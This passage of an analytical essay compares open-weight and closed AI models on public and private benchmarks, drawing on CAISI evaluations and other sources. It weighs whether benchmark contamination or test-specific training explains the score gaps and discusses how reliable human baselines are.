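GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same index but are 11 points apart on General365. A remainder of six or seven points is only about two standard errors, so one that large among 17 models could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain why all three GLM models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, have positive remainders of about the same size. General365 seems to measure something besides general ability, at least for this family.

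On average, the open-weight models from China did slightly better than predicted, mostly because of GLM, while the closed models did slightly worse. Toloka's argument implies that the Chinese models would instead fall short on unusual problems. Z.ai may have trained GLM on more logic puzzles, or the index may underrate GLM. A remainder shows that something besides general ability affected the score, but the cause could be broader generalization, relevant practice or any of the other explanations for an uneven result.

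### Open-weight models on public and private tests

If companies train for public benchmarks, their models should do relatively worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* tests this on eight private and nine public benchmarks. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. R1, for example, reached several of o1-preview's thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. In its most recent data, open-weight models are about 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

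The analysis suggests that developers of open-weight models filter out test data less thoroughly or train more for the tests. But the two groups of benchmarks differ in content. The public group includes GPQA, MMLU and school mathematics, and the private group includes ARC-AGI, WeirdML and trick questions. Open-weight models might trail further on the private group's subjects even if every question were public. According to the analysis, outside companies also sometimes run open-weight models with subtle faults, which would lower their scores.

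Leaks can even favour closed models, because their developers receive the questions during a test, while an evaluator can run an open-weight model privately. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Both problems would make open-weight models appear further behind than they are.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared the same models on public and private tests. In spring 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included a table of results for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The only private test in the table, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program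 in another programming language.

| Test (scores in %) | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 95.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
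| ExploitBench (hacking) | Public | Not tested | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 ties with Opus 4.8 on science and mathematics but trails it by 19 points on PortBench, a gap of about three standard errors, and by 17 points on ExploitBench. The two tests on which the models tie are close to saturation, and the largest gaps are on long tasks that require tools. Saturation and a weakness at such tasks can explain much of the pattern, whether the tests are public or private. Training for public tests could also produce the ties and the PortBench gap, but it does not readily explain the gap on ExploitBench, which is public.

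Another comparison in CAISI's data supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, a private test, and GPT-5.4 mini, a US model with a similar overall rating, scored 41%. However, PortBench itself counts towards those ratings.

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce and is not a neutral party in a contest between American and Chinese companies. But it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them after seeing the results. The disagreement with DeepSeek is also smaller than it appears. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as admitting that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, appears to have published a reply to CAISI's evaluations.

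CAISI's tests of Kimi show large gaps on public benchmarks as well. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but trailed it on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, 50.5% to 65.6%. The same evaluation lists 25.4% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, about half the 49.2% DeepSeek had reported. CAISI's scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its harness and token limits differ.

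The newer Kimi K3 has an ECI of 157.3, about four points below GPT-5.6 Sol. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. This 44-point gap seems large for such a small difference in general ability, so Kimi K3 probably has a specific weakness in hacking.

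WeirdML offers better evidence about unfamiliar problems, because its tasks are meant to be novel. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open-weight model had matched o1's WeirdML result after 11 months. R1-0528 fell short even though its ECI is less than one point below o1's. Interconnects AI also names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests where open-weight models are far behind, but says they do unexpectedly well on "countless random benchmarks". By July 2026, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* listed a DeepSeek model at 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, so the gap on that test had narrowed.

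One drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot check the questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues note that a company running such a test may also sell services to the developers it ranks. They recommend keeping the questions private but publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it works, much as the makers of the SAT college entrance exam do.

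### Disputed human baselines

Unusual tests often seem important because people supposedly find them easy, so a model that fails them appears to lack something basic. If people also fail a question, a low score may only mean that the question is hard or badly worded. Human scores are needed to check this, though not to compare two models.

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) disputes an earlier claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people do, arguing that the earlier research overrated people and underrated models. Both people and weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal words. Such inferences are wrong under a strict answer key, though they are useful in ordinary conversation.

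The paper also examined the probabilities that Llama-2-70B, an older model from Meta, assigned to different words. By this measure, which is more sensitive than the model's written answers, the model was almost perfectly accurate. These results show why a human baseline should come from people who answered the same questions under the same marking rules. They concern the understanding of short statements, so they don't show that people are overrated on ARC-AGI or word puzzles.

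Human scores also bear on the general-ability objection. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places people and models on one scale, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. A single scale of difficulty cannot fit both groups, so the analysis adds a version with four separate skills. One scale may still work well enough among language models, which learn from similar text in similar ways. It is least reliable for a model with unusual training, which is also when an unusual test is most likely to reveal something the index misses.
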